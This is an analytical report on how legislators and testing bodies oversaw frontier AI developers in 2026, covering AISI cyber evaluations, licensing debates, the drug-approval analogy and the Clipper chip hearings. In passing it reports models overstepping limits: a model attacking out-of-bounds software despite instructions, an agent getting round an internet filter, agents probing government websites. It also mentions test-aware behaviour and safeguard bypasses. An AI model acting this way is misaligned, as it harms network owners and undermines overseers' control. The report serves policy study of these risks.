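AISI also disclosed that a set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, though no login credentials. The result therefore shows what these models can do once inside a network, but is much weaker evidence of whether they could get in. If GPT-5.6 Sol started from the same position, the comparison between the models still holds. AISI plans to run the next version of the test from two starting points, one inside the network and one outside.

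Questioning witnesses could not have revealed the success rates, because nobody knew them. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. If a member of Parliament had asked its experts under oath before the first run, they would honestly have given the wrong answer. OpenAI might have guessed better, since it had already rated both models at its critical level for cyber risk, but it could not have stated a rate for a test it had not run. The testers also had to watch the runs to learn that both models would form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

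TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before AISI published its test result. The company said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards. At a hearing, a committee could have asked other questions, such as when OpenAI learned the result and whether anyone at the company had argued for delaying the release.

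The test did not measure how well those safeguards hold, because AISI had switched them off. Older evidence on this comes from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). Every system AISI had tested by then remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, though the time its testers needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

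Tests can also measure how often a model breaks the limits it is given. In September 2026 AISI reported on a simulated security test in which some software was out of bounds. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-bounds software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI said the test's main weakness is that a model may behave differently if it notices that its surroundings are simulated. It thought similar behaviour outside a simulation was possible, but gave no rate for it. A legislator can therefore use these figures to compare models, but not to predict how often such attacks would happen outside a simulation.

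### Who has to let the testers in?

The reviewers differ greatly in legal status. The US centre works through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements from 2024 and later renegotiated them, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted at the time that the centre had no permanent legal standing and that bills to give it one had not passed. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

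*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of 2 June, added a second American scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks to decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance.

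AISI, founded in 2023, also depends on arrangements with developers and, as its head told the House of Commons, cannot block a release.

Since 2 August, the European Union's AI Office has had the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. But a developer doesn't need the Office's permission to release a model.

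The Office used these powers within a month. It asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release in one set of requests, and asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data in another. A company that sends false or incomplete information risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions, so a European legislator wanting to follow up in public wouldn't know for certain whom to invite.

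Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, which adds private auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed. The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it creates no new legal requirement.

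| Reviewer | Legal footing, December 2026 | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISSI) | Voluntary agreements with developers | No |
| NSA and partner agencies | Executive order; developers choose whether to take part | No |
| AISI | Government body; voluntary arrangements | No |
| EU AI Office | EU law, with fines | It cannot require approval in advance, but it can restrict a model in the EU |
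| Auditors under the accord | Voluntary commitment by six companies | No, though the board committee they report to might persuade the company |

The American rows may understate what the US government can do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions in passing, without citing a legal basis, that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government evidently has some power outside its testing schemes, but without a stated legal basis, that power is hard for Congress to oversee and for a company to challenge.

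### Should a developer need permission?

Sam Altman made the best-known case for licensing at the first Senate hearing on AI oversight, in May 2023. He said he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain level of capability and revoke licences if necessary. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, proposed a safety review before wide deployment, similar to the one for new drugs. In May 2025, however, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval would be disastrous for American leadership.

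In June 2026 Sam Altman spent a week in Washington asking lawmakers to reject such a requirement. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted them instead to pay for more testing at the Commerce Department, with more government scientists who understand cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Stanciuc describes this as a request for "capacity to evaluate models rather than authority to block them".

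Altman still asks for competent government testers, but he no longer argues that their findings should bind the company. He changed his position at least a year before May 2026, when the administration reportedly considered mandatory review after concern about Anthropic's Mythos model. By June, he was defending a policy that the president had just adopted. This sequence weakens the case that he supported licensing only while it was unlikely, though it doesn't settle his motives.

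Supporters of approval can point to the gaps in a voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service lists three: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. A binding rule would also help a cautious developer, because its rivals would have to wait too. Approval is most valuable when release is irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model's weights.

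Opponents argue that requiring approval would delay useful products and help Chinese competitors. They can also doubt that the reviewers can do the job. AP reports that the US centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent head. If such a small office had to approve every release, its reviews might be slow or cursory. Requiring approval could also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and long tests, over small ones.

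Most of the harm that drew legislators to this subject in 2026 came from models under test or in internal use. Requiring approval before public release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face or the break-in at Medicare. This is a strong objection to release approval, but it does not apply to Altman's 2023 proposal, which would have licensed development itself. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has since proposed giving the government power to halt development.

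The disagreement is partly about how many models are dangerous. The independent evaluator in the earlier numerical example called 80 per cent of unsafe systems "unsafe", but also 10 per cent of safe ones. Suppose an "unsafe" verdict blocks a release. If 300 of 1,000 models are unsafe, the approval process stops 240 of them and wrongly holds up 70 safe ones. If only 30 are unsafe, it stops 24 and wrongly holds up 97, about four safe models for every dangerous one. That could still be worthwhile if a dangerous release does far more damage than a delay. People who expect catastrophes and people who expect ordinary software faults can therefore accept the same test results and disagree about approval.

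They also disagree about the cost of delay, which depends on how close the competitors are. Testers can help measure that gap by running rival models too. According to AISI, models with published weights lagged the frontier by 6 to 10 months in its internal evaluations in 2025, and the gap has since narrowed. The senators who argued about China on 30 September did so without such a figure. But a measured gap doesn't show how a foreign government would respond to American limits, so the strategic effects remain a matter of judgement.

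As a middle course, Congress could require developers to submit to tests without making them wait for permission to release their models. The proposals circulating in December include continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports, though AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what could pass. Developers could no longer avoid testing under such a law, but they could still release a model that had failed.

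### When the tester needs a favour

AISI's access to models before release is voluntary, so companies can withhold it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, AISI's head, wrote to Liam Byrne's Commons committee that Anthropic had given the model to no organisation outside the United States. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models, which the White House had reportedly asked them to withhold from AISI until American agencies had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a US official explaining that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

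Governments can give testers a legal right of access, as the EU has done, and this works for models on the European market. It is less useful to a British agency that wants to examine an unreleased model in California, where the American government can ask the developer to refuse.

The second weakness is secrecy. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August. The White House did not publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The US centre also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Agencies have good reason to withhold working attacks and benchmark details, since developers could train models to pass a known test. But AISI published success rates, costs and its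 own set-up error for Zero Energy without giving instructions for the attack.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses more on the lack of an outside check on the NSA. The NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes adding technical assessors from research centres that work for the government and don't depend on money from developers. These centres already have secure facilities, which answers the objection about secrets. However, the extra step would take time, and the government has only 30 days.

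Political direction is harder to fix. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lasted four days as director of the US centre before the administration pushed him out, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. In October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

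Critics told AP that the centre's findings could now be changed or toned down to suit the technology industry. Others replied that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money. Both outcomes are possible, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which has occurred without published reports. The same events strengthen the case against approval, because a president who can remove a director over the director's former employer could also use a licensing agency to punish a company.

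Capture means that a reviewer comes to serve the industry it reviews. AISI is at real risk of this because it helps developers fix flaws, talks to them every day and needs their goodwill to test the next model. Its record is reassuring up to a point. It published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks although it depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI evidently still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra. But outsiders can't tell how many criticisms a tester has withheld. The accord's auditors have a more direct conflict of interest, since the companies they assess will presumably pay them and can replace them.

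### Putting the agency's analysis before outsiders

Marcus's comparison with drugs is useful because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure that combines testing with public questions. Before it decides on a difficult drug, the FDA can convene an advisory committee of outside scientists, usually with someone representing patients or consumers, and it screens the members for conflicts of interest. FDA staff publish their own analysis of the company's trials, normally at least two days before the meeting, and the company publishes its case. At the meeting, both sides present their evidence, the members question them, and the public gets time to speak. The members then vote, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the result.

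The US Food and Drug Administration usually follows the votes of its advisory committees. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers meetings from 2010 to 2021 and reports that the agency's actions matched 88 per cent of the votes. The agency approved 97 per cent of the new drugs that committees supported, but also about a third of those they opposed. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), which also covers medical devices, reports disagreement in 22 per cent of voting meetings between 2008 and 2015.

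These figures do not show how much the committees influence the FDA. Committee members and FDA staff study the same trials, so they would often agree even if the staff ignored the meeting. The FDA also chooses which drugs go to a committee, and the number of meetings fell during the years Daval and colleagues studied.

Even when the agency overrules its advisers, the procedure makes objections public, so other institutions can act on them. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is an example. In the papers for a November 2020 meeting, an FDA statistician publicly disputed his colleagues' favourable reading of the trials. None of the 11 committee members voted that the main trial was good enough evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, and three members resigned. Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, later restricted coverage largely to patients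 in clinical trials, and a congressional investigation criticised how closely the FDA had worked with the manufacturer.

A similar session on GPT-6.2 Astra could have been held before its release. AISI would have published its rates and limits, OpenAI would have answered, and outside security specialists would have questioned both. They might have asked how much the set-up error helped the models and what AISI had learned about the public safeguards. The panel could have examined the attacks themselves in a closed session, as FDA committees do with trade secrets.

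The analogy with drug review fails on power and speed. A drug company cooperates with the FDA because it can't sell the drug without approval, whereas OpenAI could decline a panel's invitation as easily as Altman declined the Senate's. The FDA aims to review a standard application in about ten months, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An AI panel would need to meet within the 30-day window, and Congress or a regulator would have to make attendance compulsory. The panel would at least give legislators a technical analysis written by neither the company nor its critics, which their own hearings have lacked.

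| | Public hearing | Closed briefing | Agency review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Testimony, and documents if the committee can get them | More sensitive detail, but often only one side's account | The model itself, often without safeguards, usually if the developer agrees |
| Skill | Legislators and general staff, who depend on the witnesses they invite | The same legislators, often without an outside expert to correct the speaker | Specialists who can design, run and repeat tests |
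| Timing | Usually after a release or an incident | At short notice, before or after release | Often before release, though publication may come later |
| Power | Oath, subpoena and the threat of legislation; cannot block a release | None of its own | Mostly none; the EU AI Office can fine developers and restrict models |
| Publicity | Open session and a published record | Participants' accounts | AISI publishes many results; the US centre has stopped |

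## Have hearings changed any deployment decision?

A hearing, like most agency reviews, cannot stop a developer from releasing a model, but it may still lead the developer to change its plans. Between August and November 2026, while legislators in several countries were questioning them, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, restricted models and gave up a planned release. The companies attributed these decisions to incidents, test results or a general wish for more safety. Legislators may have influenced some of the decisions, but the evidence is thin, and it is stronger for their letters than for hearings.

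### How a hearing could reach a developer

Hearings can most reliably change deployment decisions by leading to a new law. If Congress puts a witness's proposal into a statute, every developer has to obey it. The threat of a law can work sooner. A company that expects strict rules may adopt milder ones of its own, hoping to satisfy legislators, or campaign for rules it can accept.

OpenAI's behaviour in September could be an example. As Hawley's inquiry became public, the company called for mandatory national requirements, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Three months earlier, Altman had asked Congress to fund more testing without giving the testers power to block a model. These positions are compatible because a law can require a test without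 making the result binding. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was also the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, which Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would let the industry police itself. OpenAI may therefore have wanted to prevent a stricter law as much as it wanted the requirements it called for.

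A hearing can also hurt a company's reputation with customers, investors and the engineers it hopes to hire. To prepare executives to testify, lawyers and engineers have to find out what happened, and they may fix a problem that nobody had asked about. This could happen even if the hearing itself turned out to be dull.

Sworn testimony and documents can also help a regulator or a plaintiff persuade a court to order changes. But OpenAI already faced a lawsuit and a Federal Trade Commission investigation when the 30 September hearing began.

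*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to monitor agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves, even if nobody has complained. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list the methods as reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and complain. Legislators who want to be re-elected should prefer fire alarms, because other people do most of the watching and their complaints point to problems that matter to voters.

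A hearing can also follow a reported incident, as the Senate's did after the Hugging Face attack. But relying on outside reports works badly for models that a company uses only internally, because outsiders may never notice a problem. Services Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only because OpenAI wrote to it. The main argument for placing independent evaluators permanently inside the company is that they would catch more.

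### What changes at an agency after a hearing

The best measurements of what hearings achieve concern federal agencies. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) studies improper payments, which are payments that were for the wrong amount or should not have been made at all. Both parties agree that agencies should make fewer of them, and they totalled $247 billion in fiscal year 2022. Agencies report the share of their payments that is improper, so researchers can compare a benefits office with a highway programme. Most of what government does cannot be compared this way.

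Ban and Hill compared how improper payment rates changed from 2000 to 2021 at agencies whose officials had testified about such payments and at agencies whose officials had not. They allowed for lasting differences between agencies and for anything that affected all agencies in the same year, such as a new statute. After a hearing, an agency's rate fell by an average of about 0.1 percentage points a year, and an individual programme's rate fell by about 0.17 points a year. The average programme's rate rose from 4.0 per cent in 2005 to 5.9 per cent in 2021. At 0.17 points a year, it would take about 11 years to undo that increase.

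The estimated effect depends on the method. When Ban and Hill assumed a single lasting drop instead of a gradual decline, they estimated it at a substantial 1.5 points. There was no clear effect under another method, which avoids using agencies that have already had a hearing as the comparison group. Longer hearings and more witnesses made no clear difference either. Hearings also did not noticeably improve similar agencies whose officials had not testified. That estimate is imprecise, but it gives slightly less reason to expect that questioning OpenAI will change Anthropic.

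The reported rate tended to rise in the year of the hearing. Ban and Hill think agencies were looking harder and finding more errors, as preparing for testimony should make them do. An AI company might likewise report more incidents after a hearing, and legislators shouldn't take that as proof that its models have become worse.

Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* concludes, more optimistically, that oversight has a significant effect on agencies. The data, as described in Yale Journal on Regulation's *Feinstein on Congressional Oversight of the Executive Branch*, come from inspectors general, GAO lists of management problems and newspaper editorials. For each problem, Feinstein checked whether Congress held a hearing within a year and whether the problem appeared again the following year. However, a problem can drop out of the data because editorial writers lost interest,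 and Congress may hold hearings on problems that are easier to fix. The two studies don't really conflict, since hearings could often prompt an agency to act and still reduce a large problem only slightly.

Hearings may also work through public opinion. Kriner and Schickler (2016), as summarised by Ban and Hill, found that oversight hearings can lower a president's approval rating. A president who wants to stop the decline then has a reason to change how agencies behave. For a company, the equivalent pressure would be lost customers or a falling share price.

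None of this applies directly to AI developers. Companies have less reason than agencies to care what legislators want, because agencies depend on Congress for their money and legal powers. But companies can respond faster, since they can cancel a release in an afternoon, while an agency may need years to retrain staff and replace software.

### Decisions and inquiries in 2026

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the company's account of its August pauses and the release of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters covered the first restrictions on Astra in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) and the cancelled release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses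 internet curbs* (2026) covers the late-September pause. The table lists these decisions and three others alongside what legislators had done by then.

| Date | Decision | Reason given | What legislators had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that falls short of stricter controls | It could not rule out that Astra had reached its critical level for cyber risk | Two House members had asked for a briefing |
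| Announced 18 August | OpenAI says it paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks; it keeps its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August | Tighter safety after the Hugging Face attack | 29 House Democrats had sent 23 questions |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic says it halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Better alignment and security | 19 House members had asked for hearings with chief executives |
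| 3 September | OpenAI starts releasing Astra to selected customers | It had rated Astra critical, and limited access to its full cyber abilities | House Democrats had called OpenAI's answers insufficient |
| 12 September | Anthropic commits to evaluators inside the company | Faster AI progress and the Hugging Face attack | Three senators had opened inquiries |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got round an internet filter on 20 September | The same inquiries were open |
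| Reported 28 September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | A Senate hearing was two days away |
| Mid-November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Stricter safeguards than in the version that AISI tested | Hearings had taken place in Washington, New York, Sydney and London |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic delays initial training of its next model from November to January | "A higher standard of safety", with no specific incident | The same hearings, and Democrats had won the midterm elections |

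The reasons come from the companies, which have an interest in looking responsible. Sources also differ on the reason for the pause in late September. The Associated Press connected it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, though that may not have been the company's only reason. Tom Duff Gordon said in London that GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved because it did not refuse enough, which is a somewhat different fault from straying outside its limits.

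The restrictions on internal work, the two Astra releases and the shelved release are deployment decisions in the strict sense. Training pauses can delay a deployment decision but are not strictly deployment decisions themselves.

### What the order of events rules out

OpenAI made its decisions before the hearing of 30 September, so the hearing itself cannot have caused them. The prospect of a hearing might have caused them, but OpenAI had already announced its broad pause when Altman's invitation arrived, on 25 September by the company's account. The shelving is harder to judge because the news came out three days after the invitation and the date of the decision is unclear.

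The letters of 9 and 10 September came early enough to influence both decisions. Hawley had called it reckless to continue testing after the company detected rogue behaviour. When another agent got round its controls on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused much of its other work. Hawley's criticism could explain this response, but so could the recent Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had already paused some training in August, before Hawley wrote.

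The August pauses are even less likely to have been a response to Congress. If the two-week pause was over when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, it must have begun by about 4 August. That was one day after the first request for a briefing and six days before the House Democrats sent their questions.

Legislators wrote and met so often in these months that almost any decision would have come soon after something they had done. There were 72 days from the first request on 3 August to the London hearing on 13 October, and 64 of them fell within two weeks after a letter, briefing or hearing described in earlier sections. A decision on a randomly chosen day would therefore have had an 89 per cent chance of looking like a response to legislators.

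The case that a letter affected disclosure is stronger. wallstreet-online's *Was verschweigt OpenAI?* notes that Blumenthal had asked OpenAI to provide, by 24 September, records of earlier incidents and of the websites its agents had used. OpenAI's disclosure about the two federal websites came that week and was close to what he had asked for. But reporters and outside researchers were finding similar activity at the time, so the company may have expected the news to come out anyway.

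Despite the pauses, companies also released models while under scrutiny from legislators. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra the day after House Democrats complained about its answers. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models on 22 September, while three senators' inquiries were open, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed a month after the London hearing. At most, legislators affected how and when some releases happened.

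Of the pauses in the table, only Anthropic's delay came after the autumn hearings, including three at which its staff testified. But the delay has several other possible causes. Anthropic's chief executive had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies should slow down, citing faster progress and the Hugging Face attack. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR had since estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Voters had also given Democrats control of the next Congress, which made regulation more likely with or without hearings.

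The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Its shares rose by nearly 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, but they had fallen the week before and other news may have helped, so the rise is weak evidence that investors rewarded caution. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) claims that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. That would be a bigger deployment decision than any other in November, but WPXI's report mentions only the training delay, so the claim needs confirmation.

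Hawley asked for records of OpenAI's policies and of how it handled rogue AI activity, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Such records could settle some of these questions if they show that managers discussed the senators' letters before shelving a model.

### Did testimony end up in a bill?

The leading bills on rogue AI predate the Senate hearing. Hawley announced his liability bill the day before it, and Bernie Sanders had announced his about three weeks earlier, with Greg Casar as the House sponsor. Sanders's bill would ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The testimony could not have prompted either bill, though it may still change their text. Krishnan reports that the hearing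 ended without agreement on what to do next.

Similarly, lawmakers were negotiating by 30 November to add three chip export proposals to the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. One would suspend sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, and the others concern tracking chips and restricting chipmaking equipment. Jensen Huang testified only in the following days. His answers could have won the proposals some votes. The proposals also have a better chance in a bill that Congress has to pass than they would alone, which is why opponents of Safeguard used an annual defence bill in 1969.

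Richard Blumenthal traced his 2023 framework to particular witnesses' comments, so its connection to testimony is clearer, but Congress never enacted it. The most promising example from 2026 is Australia's plan to require evaluations and incident reports. The plan followed Jason Kwon's testimony, though the Medicare break-in might have prompted it without a hearing.

Ban and Hill describe a series of hearings that culminated in a statute signed in January 2013. Congress held 30 hearings on improper payments in fiscal years 2010 to 2012, with 80 witnesses from 13 agencies. Many of the statute's requirements were already in guidance that the White House budget office had issued in 2011, so the hearings seem to have helped turn an existing practice into a legal duty, which is easier than inventing a new rule. Congress could likewise require AI companies to admit independent evaluators, as they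 have begun to do voluntarily.

### What Amodei and the Democrats plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for a law on frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
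- Government agencies or licensed testers would test models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would have access like an employee's.
- A much more capable new model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei suggests no values.

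Unlike approval before public release, these rules would cover internal models. The waiting period could also slow development significantly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a 90-day wait starting at the first release would have prevented the older model from contributing to the newer one's capabilities.

The proposals cannot simply be attributed to the autumn hearings, because Amodei was already asking for mandatory testing in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) shows. Casar replied to the November essay that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), and he still wants a ban. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei had not explained who would control the regulators,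 and that such rules would protect the leading companies from new rivals, Freedom Bunker reports.

Democrats will choose the committee chairs from January 2027, which will give them control over hearings and more control over subpoenas. But the plans AP describes are for legislation and do not include a particular AI hearing. Bills and drafts in circulation would set federal safety standards, and some lawmakers want developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. Members have not agreed whether federal rules should override state ones or whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. President Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry, so a strong bill may need enough Republican votes to override a veto.

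### Do hearings stand in for laws?

A sceptic would say that hearings let legislators look busy, since a senator can win votes by scolding an executive on camera without having to vote on a bill that might harm the industry. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha reads an earlier essay by Amodei as a warning that AI policy cannot remain "a series of after-the-fact hearings". Congress has done little to refute this criticism. Business Standard recalls that the working group behind the Senate's closed AI forums recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and its safeguards, but that little followed. A children's internet safety bill with bipartisan support has stalled repeatedly.

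Defenders of hearings can answer that hearings help legislators prepare laws. Drafters can learn from testimony which duties companies will accept and where existing law falls short. OpenAI and Anthropic told an Australian committee that they would welcome a duty to report incidents, which made it harder for either company to oppose such a duty elsewhere.

The sceptical view also applies more to the Senate as a whole than to the senators asking the questions. Hawley and Blumenthal, who have led much of the Senate's questioning of AI companies, have both proposed binding laws. They still have to persuade their colleagues, most of whom weren't at the hearings, and a president who prefers voluntary commitments.

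Preparing legislation through hearings is slow, however. It took 30 hearings over three years to produce the 2013 statute on improper payments, even though the parties agreed and much of the text already existed as guidance. At OpenAI's pace in the autumn of 2026, a company could release more than a dozen models in three years.

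## Which features of a dual-use system make public scrutiny effective?

Half the Senate voted to cut off funding for Safeguard in 1969, but no AI hearing in 2026 has clearly come as close to stopping a deployment. The legislators' skill and motives may explain part of the difference, but some technologies are also easier to question in public than others. Two disputes from the intervening years, over an encryption chip and a flu virus, help show why. In both, senators questioned officials and outside experts about a dual-use technology while the government kept some of the relevant information secret.

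### Six features and how they might help

A committee's main difficulty is checking what witnesses tell it. This is easier if a claim rests on open knowledge, such as physics or published mathematics, because outsiders can test it without the developer's cooperation. A witness who knows that a claim can be tested has less reason to exaggerate. Giving independent experts access to the system also helps, since they can find faults that nobody could deduce from published information.

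Hearings are also more effective before a decision is made, when testimony can still affect it and opponents have a reason to prepare properly. Afterwards, officials mostly explain what they have already done. It also helps if the legislature has power over the decision, such as control of money the project needs, because witnesses then want something from the committee and should answer more fully.

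Secrecy can undo these advantages. If the key facts would help an attacker, a witness can decline to answer the hardest questions, and the public can't tell whether the withheld facts support him. The sixth feature is public disagreement among officials or experts on the proponents' own side. The dissenters know the project's weak points, and people take their doubts seriously because they normally expect them to defend the project.

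### A telephone chip with a key for the police

In April 1993 President Clinton announced a plan for encrypted communications that the police could still tap. It relied on the Clipper chip. Each chip had its own key, and the government would keep a copy in two halves, held by different custodians. At the start of a call the chip sent out a short block of data. Police with a court order could use that block and the two halves to decode the conversation. The NSA had designed the encryption method, called Skipjack, and kept it secret.

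Nobody had to use the Clipper chip, but the government could make it attractive. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, which made it hard to export, but the administration agreed to let companies export products containing Clipper. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that AT&T had planned to sell a telephone scrambler with ordinary encryption. The government persuaded the company to use Clipper instead and agreed to buy a significant number of the devices.

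Critics asked why anyone should trust Skipjack, a secret encryption method, so the government invited outside experts to inspect it, and five accepted. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard method of the time, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, each halving offsets one extra bit, so after 36 years breaking Skipjack this way would cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993.

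The reviewers also looked for shortcuts and found none, but they relied heavily on the NSA in that search. They had about five weeks, and a review as extensive as the NSA's would have taken many years of work, so they concentrated on how the agency had designed and tested Skipjack, and ran some further tests with help from its staff. One of the five reviewers, David Maher, was working on AT&T's Clipper product at the time. The reviewers acknowledged that users' security depended on the whole system, but left most of it for a later report.

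### What did the Clipper hearings miss?

Senate and House subcommittees both held hearings on 3 May 1994. McCandlish (1994), in *EFF Summary of May 3 1994 Clipper and Digital Telephony Hearings*, wrote that the Senate session produced few new developments. He had reason to claim that it had produced more, because he worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed Clipper and whose director testified in the House.

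The senators got two useful concessions. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate session, asked whether criminals would really use a code to which the government held the keys. Neither the Justice Department's witness nor Raymond Kammer of NIST could assure him that they would. Kammer also conceded that the programme might need more money, which could have given Congress influence over a plan that the executive had so far pursued alone.

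Outside witnesses used open knowledge to challenge official claims. Officials had claimed that few foreign encryption products existed, but Stephen Walker, who ran a security company, said his firm had found more than 340 and displayed several. In *Key Escrow*, Whitfield Diffie (1994), one of the inventors of modern public-key encryption, used the announced key lengths to argue that the feature giving police access weakened the system. With little more than twice the work needed to break one message, he argued, an attacker could read everything the same chip had ever encrypted. He also complained that the FBI had told the subcommittee of numerous convictions from electronic surveillance without naming any defendant, court or case, so nobody could study the claim.

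The NSA's director, McConnell, told the senators, "I believe we have developed the best technical approach to date." In his prepared statement, *Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Technology and the Law Subcommittee* (McConnell, 1994), he did not mention any way a user could keep the encryption while blocking police access.

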